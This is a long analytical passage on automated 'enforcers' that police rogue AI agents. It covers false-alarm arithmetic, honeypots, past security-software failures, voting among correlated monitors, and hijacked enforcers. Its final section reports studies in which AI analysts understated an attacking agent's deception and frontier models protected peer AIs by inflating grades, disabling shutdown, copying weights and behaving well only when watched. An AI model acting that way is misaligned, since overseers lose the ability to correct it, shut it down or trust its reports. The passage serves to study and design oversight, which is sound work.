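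Later work supports him. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the fallacy persisted and that it was still unclear how low a false-alarm rate must be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its makers had expected. They later traced the excess to the base rate.

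However, the base rate depends on where the enforcer looks, so an enforcer is much less likely to stop the wrong system when it acts on a small group already under suspicion than when it sweeps the whole internet. More than half of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board in July joined the attack. If someone had applied the detector from the example to all 1,200 and no others, more than 99.9 percent of the agents it flagged would have been rogue. OpenAI hardly needed a detector there, since stopping all 1,200 would have stopped more rogue agents than legitimate ones, and the legitimate ones were only taking part in a test.

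### When a 1 percent suspicion is enough

An enforcer whose targets are 99 percent innocent sounds indefensible, but a rogue AI might do so much harm that acting on its alarms is still worthwhile. Call the cost of a wrong suppression W, the cost of missing a rogue AI M, and the probability that a particular agent is rogue p. Suppressing the agent does harm only if it is innocent, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W. Leaving it alone does harm only if it is rogue, so the expected cost is pM. Suppression is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, which rearranges to:

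p > W/(W + M)

If M is 10,000 times W, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.01 percent. A flagged agent in the example has about a 1 percent chance of being rogue, roughly a hundred times the threshold, so suppressing all 1,010 flagged agents looks justified. Doing so causes 1,000W of harm through wrong suppressions and prevents about 99,000W of harm from rogue agents. The harm prevented would exceed the harm caused as long as a miss was more than about 100 times as harmful as a wrong suppression.

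This is a serious answer to the base-rate objection. People already accept similar odds from fire alarms, and evacuate buildings even though most alarms are false. But an evacuation takes only a few minutes, and the people it inconveniences are the same people it protects. The owners of 1,000 legitimate agents might lose a day's orders or a hospital's appointment system, mainly for the benefit of others. The overall benefit can justify the policy, but these owners would still have a good claim to compensation.

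If the enforcer's errors are random, it wrongly stops different agents each time. Suppose it checks every agent once a day, with an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm. Over a year, a legitimate agent has about a 31 percent chance (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵) of being wrongly stopped at least once. If the errors are systematic, most owners are unaffected, but a security tester may find that the enforcer stops her agent every day.

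The rule is also only as reliable as the estimate of M. An agent that the detector does not flag still has about a one-in-ten-million chance of being rogue. If someone sets M above ten million times W, which is easy to do when the feared outcome is human extinction, the rule implies shutting down all million agents, flagged or not. One reply is that W would rise if enough agents were shut down. The thousandth shutdown may do about as much harm as the first, but shutting down every agent at once would leave nobody with a substitute and could itself cause a disaster. This reply rules out shutting down every agent, but an official with an alarming estimate of M could still justify a great many shutdowns.

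W is also higher for some targets. If the enforcer stops Hugging Face's analysis agents during an attack, it harms an innocent company and helps the attacker. A single average for W hides this variation and will be too low if false alarms fall mostly on defenders.

### Pausing before deleting

An enforcer can reduce the harm from false alarms by pausing a suspect and checking again before doing anything permanent. Suppose the owner of a legitimate agent loses a hundredth of W when it is paused, and a slower check during the pause clears 90 percent of legitimate agents but also wrongly clears one rogue agent in 1,000. Pausing the 1,000 legitimate agents causes a loss of 10W, permanently stopping the 100 that the check fails to clear adds 100W, and the small chance of releasing a rogue agent adds about 99W. The total is roughly 209W, compared with 1,000W for suppressing every flagged agent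 at once.

A second check that spares more innocent agents can be worse overall. Suppose it clears 99 percent of the legitimate agents but releases one rogue agent in 100. Only ten innocent owners lose their agents permanently. The pauses do 10W of harm, the permanent stops 10W and the released rogues about 990W. The total is 1,010W, slightly more than with immediate suppression. When releasing a rogue agent is 10,000 times worse than permanently stopping an innocent one, the second check must very rarely release rogue agents, even if it then leaves more innocent ones stopped.

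These figures are based on the assumption that the pause works and does little harm. Control Room revokes an agent's access to its model, which is easy to reverse if the agent was summarising documents but may do lasting damage if it was halfway through a payment or controlling a chemical process. A pause also does little against a rogue AI with copies running elsewhere.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a similar middle course, using policies based on waiting times. It argues that acting on every signal is wasteful because so many are false, while ignoring them makes the detector useless. For an enforcer, waiting is attractive when it can watch a suspect closely in the meantime, but dangerous when a rogue AI needs only a few minutes to copy itself.

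Somebody also has to do the second check. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* recommends accepting more false positives, which human analysts then sift, rather than risking missing a real attack. That is sensible if the analysts have time, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67 percent unreviewed. If paused agents wait in the same queue, many will stay paused because nobody reviews them, which amounts to shutting them down.

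Axelsson also pointed to research on industrial plants and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm when half its warnings are false. This distrust is a weakness in a real attack, but it also protects the innocent, because a sceptical operator doesn't act on every alarm. An automatic enforcer keeps acting on false alarms, however many there have been.

### How well monitors perform

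The formula requires a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and good measurements of both are hard to find. Anthropic's test of its own monitor gives some idea of the detection rate, but it can't measure false alarms because it consisted entirely of simulated attacks. The monitor reliably caught only eight of the 40. At that 20 percent rate, the detector in the example would flag two rogue agents along with the same 1,000 legitimate ones.

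Mittelsteadt and colleagues report false-positive rates as high as 99 percent for ordinary security alerts in some environments. The figure comes from a qualitative study of analysts' views, so it is better evidence of what the job feels like than of the precise rate. It is the share of alarms that are false, whereas the 0.1 percent in the example is the share of legitimate agents that are wrongly flagged. Both rates occur in the example, so a vendor can truthfully advertise 99.9 percent accuracy on legitimate agents while 99 percent of its alarms are false.

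AI seems to help people work through alerts. In a controlled benchmark by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, analysts with AI assistance finished investigations 45 to 61 percent faster than analysts without it, and were more accurate. In another exercise on a simulated network, human analysts worked alongside CyberAlly, a partly autonomous agent trained on two years of incident data. The average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes, and half as many alerts needed human review.

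These gains in speed and workload are large, but they don't show how often the systems make mistakes. A system can halve the number of alerts by throwing away real ones, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that an AI might minimize alerts at the expense of accurate detection. They also note that there are few independent evaluations under operational conditions. The CyberAlly analysts checked every output at first and let the system handle routine decisions only once it had proved reliable, which seems a sensible way to introduce an enforcer too.

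Measuring a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of testing. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n independent trials with legitimate agents, then by a standard rule of thumb we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. To show that it wrongly flags fewer than one agent in 100,000, its makers would need about 300,000 trials without a false alarm. The trials would also have to include security testers and other difficult cases in realistic proportions.

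### When nobody knows whose attack it is

In a real crisis, an enforcer might correctly recognise an attack but misidentify who is behind it. The RAND exercise "Robot Insurgency", which Smith and colleagues described in October 2025, explored how that uncertainty would affect a government.

Fifty people took part in the four runs, which were held over two months starting in spring 2025. Seventeen were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. Each group spent two hours on the same crisis. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who had launched it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, were spreading worldwide, and had begun to take over factories.

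The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on the suspect. If China had launched the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks. Since a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, players wanted a way to trace AI agents to their owners quickly and to establish whether an attack was deliberate or accidental.

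They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Players in every run doubted that the government could shut down such machines on a large scale and wanted ways to stop particular systems instead.

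The players' reasoning is useful, although four discussions cannot predict what a real government would do and RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. An enforcer can isolate a compromised data centre without first settling who is responsible, because isolation is defensible whether a state, a criminal or nobody is directing the software inside. Breaking into computers in China to delete the same software is much harder to defend if the attribution is wrong, and W could then include the harm from a war.

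### Decoys that no legitimate agent should touch

Since false alarms cause most of the harm in the calculation, defenders could look for evidence that innocent agents almost never produce. A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake server, document or password, that has no legitimate use, so anyone who touches it is suspect. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend honeypots for hostile AI agents and expect "near-zero false positives" from them. A company could plant files that resemble its AI model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and raise an alarm if an agent tried to copy them. Decoys that appear to offer computing power, cloud passwords or cryptocurrency might also attract a rogue AI looking for resources.

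A decoy can be valuable even if most rogue agents never find it. Suppose that three of the ten rogue agents in the example touch a decoy, but only one in a million legitimate agents does. The enforcer then has about four targets, three of them rogue. That is a far better basis for action than 1,010 targets of which ten are rogue, although seven rogue agents remain undetected.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, has put a fake server on the open internet to detect AI agents. The server contains hidden instructions that an AI agent might follow but a person or simple program would almost certainly ignore. It also measures response times, because AI agents reply much faster than people. By early 2026 the project had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts and identified 14 possible AI agents, three of them confirmed by both methods. Both tests detect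 only signs of AI involvement, so an agent obeying a criminal would trigger them as easily as a rogue one. The server also attracts mainly opportunistic scanning, so its count is weak evidence about more selective attackers.

Rogue AIs may learn to avoid decoys, though people find this surprisingly hard. In one large study, all 120 professional security testers exploring a network interacted with its decoys, including those the researchers had warned. A capable agent might do better by checking whether a server's files and settings are consistent. Fake passwords are harder to spot, because the only way to test one is to use it. They might have worked against the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, which used login credentials they had found online.

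The low false-alarm rate also depends on where the decoy is placed. An agent told to tidy every folder on a server may open the decoy files too, and a security firm may probe a fake server because its client asked it to probe all of them. Touching a decoy inside a company is good evidence that an agent has exceeded its permissions. That is enough to justify pausing the agent, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a bad instruction, a software fault or a rogue AI.

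Deliberate framing is a bigger problem, because false-alarm rates measured on ordinary mistakes don't account for it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention a case in which attackers fed the web addresses of legitimate security companies into research honeypots. Other security operators relied on records from these decoys and blocked the companies. Somebody who wanted to damage a competitor, or to remove the defenders before an attack, could try to use an enforcer in the same way, and would gain most from one that acted automatically and permanently. Pausing the accused system first and giving its owner a chance to reply both limit the damage. Requiring evidence from a second source that the attacker could not easily have contaminated also helps.

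## How one enforcer's error spreads, and whether several are safer

The false-alarm rates in the examples above describe mistakes that an enforcer makes one at a time. When copies of an enforcer run on millions of machines, one faulty rule can cause the same mistake on all of them within an hour or two. The number of errors over ten years might be no higher, but the harm happens all at once, so nobody has a substitute to switch to and repair crews are needed everywhere.

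Ordinary security software already carries this risk, for reasons that also apply to enforcers. It runs with high privileges because a program cannot stop malicious code that has more control over the machine than it does. Its makers want it on every machine because attackers look for the ones without it. The makers also update it automatically, since new attacks appear faster than customers would install updates by hand. This makes the software a single point of failure, a component whose failure brings down everything that depends on it.

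### Two updates that disabled the computers they protected

On April 21, 2010, the security company McAfee sent out an update meant to catch the Wecorl virus. On computers running one version of Windows XP, the update flagged svchost.exe, a legitimate file that Windows needs. Those computers restarted repeatedly and lost their network connection, according to *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010). Many companies distributed McAfee's updates through a central tool, which seems to have spread the faulty one faster. The same tool could not undo the damage, because the affected computers were off the network. Technicians generally had to visit each computer, and one of Bruneau's readers had 1,000 to fix.

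McAfee said that a recent change to its testing environment had let the faulty file through. It also said that the update affected less than half of one percent of its business customers, but refused to say how many machines. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions guesses of up to 300,000, and an estimate of 30 minutes' labour for each. If both figures are right, the repairs took 150,000 hours. McAfee issued a corrected update the same day. Late the next day, it estimated that most of the affected systems were running again, according to AFP's *McAfee* (2010). Deccan Herald's *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk* reported that about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals had meanwhile postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumas.

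The second case involved CrowdStrike, which now sells the AI kill switch described earlier. Part of its Falcon program runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a detection feature that the company added in February 2024. The feature's definition listed 21 pieces of information to compare with patterns of known attacks, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first few pattern updates accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never looked it up. A new update on July 19 required a specific value. An automatic checker compared the update with the faulty definition and approved it for release. When the program on customers' machines tried to read the missing item, Windows crashed.

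CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) cites Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million devices had been affected by then, an average of about 109,000 a minute. TechTarget noted that the failure halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97 percent of the usual number of Windows machines were back online after five days and about 99 percent after ten. The first repairs were manual, and the company introduced automated methods on July 22.

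CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind on the program itself, but at that time it did not let them delay the rapid pattern updates. Customers who ran older versions as a precaution therefore received the faulty update at about the same time as everyone else.

### What carries over to AI enforcers

McAfee's program attacked a healthy file after a false positive, while CrowdStrike's crashed in the middle of a comparison. An AI enforcer could also misjudge or crash, and if agents need its permission to act, a breakdown must either stop them or let them carry on unchecked. Control Room stops all output when it fails, which is sensible for research jobs. But if hospitals and payment systems relied on agents behind a similar enforcer, its breakdown would stop them all. Letting the agents carry on would avoid that, but it would give a rogue AI a good reason to cause a breakdown.

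In both cases, the repair took far longer than the error because the error had destroyed the means of repairing it. Enforcers that run inside the machines they police would have the same weakness. Recovery should be faster with chokepoint enforcement, because an agent wrongly cut off from its model is still on a working computer, and an operator can restore its access from outside.

An AI enforcer would also be harder to repair. Engineers could find the line that named svchost.exe and the missing 21st item, and both companies had a correction within a day. CrowdStrike stressed that its faulty update was separate from the AI models in its product. If a neural network starts to flag harmless payroll agents, engineers may find no such specific error. They can return to the previous version, but they may not learn what went wrong or whether the next version has the same fault.

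An enforcer's errors may also be harder to notice than a crash that puts blue screens on millions of computers. If an update left every copy of the enforcer unable to recognise one kind of rogue AI, there would be no symptoms until such an AI appeared, and then every copy would miss it.

### Welchia and BrickerBot

McAfee's and CrowdStrike's customers had chosen to install the software, but a hunter/killer AI would enter machines whose owners had never agreed to it. At least two people have released programs that did this for what they presented as a good purpose.

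The Blaster worm, which copied itself between computers through a flaw in Windows, infected more than 100,000 machines in its first week in August 2003. A week after Blaster appeared, somebody released another worm, Welchia. Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, called it an apparently "misguided attempt to do good". Welchia broke in through the same flaw, removed Blaster if it was there, and tried to download and install Microsoft's patch.

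While looking for new machines, Welchia generated so much traffic that it blocked networks. The US Navy's network had escaped Blaster because its antivirus software recognised that worm, but Welchia got in and almost halted web services for 50,000 computers. According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), the Navy contained it by Wednesday morning, after the antivirus company Symantec supplied a way to detect it on Monday night. Internet News' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* reported that the State Department cut off communications between its domestic and overseas offices during its own clean-up. Welchia was meant to remove Blaster, but a Symantec manager quoted in Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* said that it was preventing administrators from cleaning up after the earlier worm. Blaster was still spreading a year later.

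BrickerBot, which the security company Radware described in April 2017, was designed to be more destructive. It logged in to cameras, routers and similar devices that still had their factory passwords, then corrupted their storage so that they stopped working. Often the only practical fix was to replace the device. BrickerBot's anonymous creator claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices, though nobody has confirmed that figure. He said he wanted to keep the devices out of botnets, networks of hijacked machines that criminals use for attacks. One botnet, Mirai, had disrupted many large websites in 2016.

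The author had some justification, because an insecure camera mostly harms strangers, which gives its owner little reason to fix it, and a dead camera cannot attack anyone. But he could not know which devices mattered to someone, and owners bore a loss that manufacturers could have prevented by giving each device its own password.

### Bontchev's objections to "good" viruses

Well before either case, the antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev collected the objections to such programs in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994). He asked the members of an online forum about viruses why they rejected the idea and sorted their answers into twelve objections, seven of which concern what the program does to other people's machines.

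| Objection | Welchia | BrickerBot |
|---|---|---|
| The author cannot control where it spreads | It reached networks that Blaster had not | Weaker here, because a dead device passes nothing on |
| Defences cannot tell it from a malicious program | Symantec rated it a severe threat | Radware's decoys recorded it as an attack |
| It wastes resources | It flooded networks | It destroyed working hardware |
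| The author cannot recall a faulty version | He had no known way to recall it | No correction would revive a dead device |
| It may not suit every system | Symantec warned of instability | It made no allowance for devices doing important work |
| An ordinary program would do the job as well | Microsoft already offered a patch | A new password would have protected many devices |
| It changes people's property without permission | Yes | Yes, and often permanently |

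The remaining five are that the program may void a software maker's support, that an attacker could modify it to carry something harmful, that it gives irresponsible virus writers an excuse, that users lose trust in their machines, and that people will refuse anything called a virus.

Welchia bears out the technical objections almost completely, but the objection about ordinary programs is less convincing than it looks. Microsoft's patch had been available for a month when Welchia struck, but the Navy was still testing it because faulty patches had caused trouble before. A remedy that installs itself has an advantage over one that people leave uninstalled. Supporters of a hunter could add that a rogue AI might block every ordinary method of removal from a machine it controlled, and that a government would test its hunter and limit its traffic, which Welchia's author evidently did not.

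The objection about permission would remain even with better engineering. Bontchev thought a self-copying program could be acceptable if it entered a machine only with a cryptographically signed invitation from the owner, proved its identity, and let the owner order it to stop. Companies that wanted protection could invite an enforcer in advance, but a thief running a stolen model would not, so an enforcer that waited for an invitation would be no use against the thief.

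Such a program can do damage even when it has permission to run. In 1982 two researchers at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center ran a program that copied itself to idle computers on their own network. Copies left running overnight became corrupted and crashed machines across the network, so the researchers gave up the experiments. Bontchev's most successful example was a company's central system for updating antivirus software on its own computers. He wrote that if the software had a bug, the same system could easily deliver the correction. Sixteen years later, a bug in McAfee's software took customers' computers off the network, so their update systems could not deliver the correction.

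### Asking several enforcers to agree

An obvious way to guard against errors like these is to require several different enforcers to agree before any of them acts. If McAfee's program could have removed svchost.exe only when a competitor's program also flagged it, the file would probably have been left in place.

Suppose three enforcers judge every agent and suppress it only if at least two of them consider it rogue. Each has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and misses 1 percent of rogue agents. If each enforcer has an error rate of e and their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong about the same agent is 3e² − 2e³. That is about 0.0003 percent for false positives and about 0.03 percent for misses. Among the million agents in the earlier example, the vote would wrongly suppress about three legitimate ones, compared with 1,000 for a single enforcer.

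This result depends on independence. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single fault that makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. CrowdStrike's checker and its update had one, since both relied on the same faulty definition. A simple way to include common causes is to assume that a fraction β of each enforcer's errors also affects the others. The vote then fails whenever the shared fault occurs, and sometimes when it does not:

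error rate of the vote ≈ βe + 3[(1 − β)e]²

With β at 10 percent, the false-positive rate is about 0.01 percent and the miss rate about 0.12 percent.

| Who must agree | False positives, independent errors | Misses, independent errors | False positives, 10% shared | Misses, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One enforcer on its own | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.3% | 0.0001% | 0.28% | 0.1% |
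| Two of three | 0.0003% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| All three | 0.0000001% | 3% | 0.01% | 2.8% |

If a tenth of the errors were shared, the vote would wrongly suppress about 100 legitimate agents in the example instead of three. That is still a tenth as many as one enforcer would wrongly suppress, so voting is worthwhile. But shared errors cause nearly all of these mistakes, and adding a fourth or fifth enforcer with the same faults would barely reduce them.

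The table also shows that false positives rise to about 0.3 percent when any one of several enforcers may act alone, without a vote, because each adds its own mistakes to those of the others. Three companies or governments that each released an enforcer would create this arrangement without anyone choosing it.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested software engineers' hope that separate teams would make different mistakes. They used 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently from one specification. Across a million trial runs, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some parts of the problem were difficult, and different people made mistakes in the same places.

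AI models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

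The 60 percent figure should not be used as β in the formula, because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, whereas β depends on how often they are wrong about the same agent. These researchers also did not test the models as enforcers. Still, the results suggest that a β of 10 percent may be optimistic. If β were 50 percent, the vote would only halve the false-positive rate of a single enforcer, to about 0.05 percent.

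The findings also give a reason not to choose just the three best models, since a somewhat less accurate enforcer that works differently may add more to the vote. One enforcer might read an agent's commands, another might look only at network traffic, and a third could be an ordinary program that checks whether the agent has touched a decoy. They should also use different records, because otherwise an attacker could mislead all of them by contaminating one source, as in the honeypot case described earlier.

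A capable rogue AI makes the problem worse because it can keep trying disguises until one deceives two enforcers out of three. Error rates from ordinary testing don't account for this, since they describe cases that arise more or less at random. If two enforcers resemble each other, a disguise that deceives one may also deceive the other.

### Delay, and enforcers that fight each other

Three enforcers that decide by majority vote can act only once two of them agree. If each takes a few seconds, the delay hardly matters, since even the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed hours. But the most independent enforcers are likely to belong to different companies or countries, which may insist that a person approve each vote, and a decision could then take longer than the attack. Voting also misses more rogue AIs when one of the three enforcers is offline, because the other two must then both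 recognise the rogue AI. If their errors are independent, the miss rate rises from 0.03 percent to about 2 percent.

One solution is to let any single enforcer pause an agent but require a second to agree before anybody deletes it. In the example with a million agents and 10 percent of errors shared, enforcers acting alone would pause about 2,800 legitimate agents, and enforcers in agreement would delete about 100. If a pause again does a hundredth of the harm of a wrongful deletion (W), the total harm to legitimate agents is about 130W, compared with 1,000W when one enforcer deletes everything it flags. The rule is nearly as fast as a single enforcer and nearly as cautious as a vote, provided that pausing does as little harm as assumed.

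Enforcers may also mistake each other for rogue AIs. An enforcer breaks into machines, copies itself and deletes other software, and another enforcer should be looking for that behavior. Symantec's antivirus software removed Welchia while Welchia was removing Blaster. Bontchev mentions older viruses that deleted a rival and took its place, and one called Neuroquila that disabled several antivirus programs. If two enforcers had orders to defend themselves, a single false positive could start a fight between them on machines that belonged to neither side.

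Signed identities would let enforcers recognise each other, but a signature does not prove that an enforcer is still working properly. A safer rule might allow an enforcer to report another to its human operators and refuse its requests, but not to attack it. People would then have to deal with the faulty enforcer, at whatever speed they could manage.

### Many disconnected systems

*Developing safer AI* (2025), an article in the journal *AI and Society*, proposes a world in which no enforcer is dominant. It rejects an AI Nanny because the Nanny would have to remain benevolent for ever and somebody might seize it. It also rejects a ban, which seems hopeless because countries will go on developing AI for defence. The article recommends that governments use subsidies and regulation to encourage competing and technically incompatible AI systems. They could use antitrust law, in particular the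 Sherman Act in the United States, to limit the domain of any one system, and could restrict communication between AI systems across borders. Countries could then call on many powerful, largely disconnected systems to identify and neutralise a rogue one.

The proposal has two advantages over an international agreement. It relies on steps that countries might take in their own interest, and technical incompatibility would stop many faults from spreading. A bad update for one system would not affect another, just as CrowdStrike's did not affect Mac and Linux computers.

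Even enforcers that have never exchanged a message may make the same mistake if their developers trained them on the same data. Enforcers that vote also need some contact, at least to agree on which agent they are judging. A rogue AI operating in several countries would leave a different part of the evidence in each, so enforcers that cannot share evidence may each have too little to act on. But sharing it requires a common channel, through which false evidence could reach them all. A channel that carried only evidence and votes, with no updates or commands, might be a reasonable compromise.

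Without a rule about who may act, the arrangement would also resemble the second row of the table, where any system can suppress an agent and false positives add up. Yoshua Bengio's proposed network of laboratories, discussed below, raises the related question of who would set such a rule.

### Staged rollout, rate limits and rollback

Even a single enforcer can limit how fast its errors spread. After the 2024 failure, CrowdStrike introduced staged rollout for its pattern updates. A new update goes first to a small test group, then to successively larger groups. The company pauses at each stage to look for crashes or a surge in false positives, and withdraws the update if problems appear. Customers can now also choose when and where to install it. The idea of testing updates on a small group first is older. One of Bruneau's readers wrote in 2010 that his organisation tried McAfee's updates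 on a group of computers before releasing them to the rest, and that this had served it well. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1 percent of the 8.5 million machines that eventually crashed, and then withdrawn it, the update would have disabled only 85,000.

Holding back updates delays protection. The Navy's careful testing of Microsoft's patch left the Navy open to the Welchia worm, and one of its officers later wished it had installed the patch two days earlier. CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* warned customers who paused updates altogether that the product would become less effective over time. An enforcer can reduce the conflict between caution and speed by separating detection from action. A new rule could go to every machine at once but only report what it would have stopped, and permission to suppress agents could follow in stages. People would soon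 see if the rule was going to stop every payroll agent in the country, and in an emergency they could act on its reports by hand.

A staged rollout catches only the faults that appear before it finishes. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers at once, so even a short trial would have exposed it. But a rule that misjudges agents preparing annual accounts might pass every trial in June and cause damage only in January, when agents are doing that work.

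A rate limit helps with faults that get through. In the example with a million agents, a detector normally flags about 1,010 of them in one sweep. If the enforcer needed approval to continue after 2,000 suppressions in a day, and a bad update flagged all million agents, it would suppress at most 0.2 percent of them before people investigated. But a rogue AI that made more than 2,000 copies of itself a day would multiply faster than the enforcer could suppress the copies without approval, and one that understood the limit could use it up with decoys. Designers could therefore set a generous limit for pauses and a strict one for deletions, with separate limits for hospitals and other essential services.

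Rolling software back to an earlier version works only if it also reverses what the faulty version did. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in 78 minutes, but that did not fix machines that had already crashed. An enforcer would need to keep each suspended agent's files, memory and permissions so that its owner could resume the work. Operators would also need a way to restore them without going through the enforcer. If the suspended agent really is a rogue AI, the stored copy is dangerous because someone could steal or restart it. Operators could keep the copy encrypted and offline, then delete it once the owner's time to appeal had run out.

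## Enforcers that are hijacked or turn rogue themselves

Staged updates and majority votes guard against honest mistakes. They offer less protection when an enforcer works for an intruder, sides with the systems it polices, or pursues a goal its makers never meant to give it. All of this can happen while the same people remain officially in charge and believe that the enforcer is doing its job. (They may also misuse an obedient enforcer themselves, which is a separate problem discussed below.)

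### When an intruder takes control

In 2020, intruders hijacked Orion, a network-monitoring product from SolarWinds that had some of the privileges an enforcer would have. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service. Customers gave Orion wide access so it could monitor their networks, and often gave it the passwords to manage their equipment. The intruders got into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and hid a back door in updates released between March and June. Because SolarWinds had signed the updates, customers' computers accepted them as genuine. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed them.

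The intruders went deeper into only a few of these networks. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly one in every 165 customers who could have installed the update. For everyone else, Orion kept working normally. The back door also lay dormant for up to two weeks, so a staged rollout lasting a few days would not have exposed it. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, uncovered the operation in December 2020 after noticing an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. The US cybersecurity agency CISA then ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion or switch it off, so they lost part of their network monitoring just as they began to search for the intruders.

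A hijacked enforcer could do more damage than Orion did, because it has authority to delete software as well as monitor it. An intruder could use it to delete the defenders' own agents, and the deletions would look like ordinary enforcement. The intruder might gain more by only instructing it to ignore one particular rogue AI. Few people would question the lack of reports, since an enforcer usually has nothing to report when no AI has gone rogue.

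Besides tampering with updates, an intruder could steal the credentials of the enforcer's operators, or mislead the enforcer through the material it examines. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute reported that attackers can turn AI agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI against the people who use them for defence. The institute advises organisations not to use such agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It does not think human approval solves the problem, because people working under time pressure tend to approve whatever the agent proposes. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you* reports that neither developer had responded to a request for comment by publication. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told ITPro that the finding shouldn't rule out AI for defensive work.

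Mahammadli is probably right about an assistant that reads a file and writes a report for a person to check. The institute's warning applies most strongly to agents that, like most AI enforcers, read untrusted material and can also run commands or reach critical systems.

Operators are most likely to catch a hijacking through evidence that the enforcer does not control, such as the unfamiliar phone in FireEye's case. They can keep their own list of the orders they give and compare it with what the enforcer did. A second team can also build the software from the same source code and check that the result matches the version on customers' machines. This check would probably have exposed the Orion back door, because the intruders inserted it during the build and left the stored source code clean.

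### When the enforcer sides with its targets

An AI enforcer may go easy on other AI systems without any intruder telling it to. METR's investigators saw a mild form of this when they used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack on Hugging Face. The AI analysts often took the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described how an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code, but didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst suggested the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compared this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers had approved the job.

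METR found no evidence that the AI analysts understated anything on purpose, though it could not rule that out. About 5 percent of the attacking agents ran on the same model as the analysts, but a simpler explanation for the understatement is that the analysts accepted the one-sided account in a long transcript. In an enforcer, the result would be equally bad either way. Albergotti concluded that using AI to counter AI had failed its first real test, which slightly overstates the case. METR believes that people with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but the investigators did not have it.

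*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) also tested directly whether models protect other models from shutdown, by giving eight models jobs at a fictional company called OpenBrain. In some tests the model graded another AI's work, and in others it managed the server that held the other AI's weights. If it did its job faithfully, the company would shut down or delete the other AI. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* describes one version in which company policy set a pass mark of 80 for factual answers, and the other AI's true score was below it. Nobody told the model to protect the other AI. It learned only how well the two had worked together, expressed as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of ten.

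All eight models protected the other AI in at least some tests. Some inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown, or copied its weights to another server, and some behaved properly only when they thought people were watching. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled a trusted colleague's shutdown in 99.7 percent of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a colleague's weights in up to 97 percent. GPT-5.2 was more moderate and never copied weights, according to *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task as unethical and argued that the other AI deserved an appeal, which is reasonable given the false-alarm rates above. People can see a refusal and give the job to another system, but they may never discover an inflated grade.

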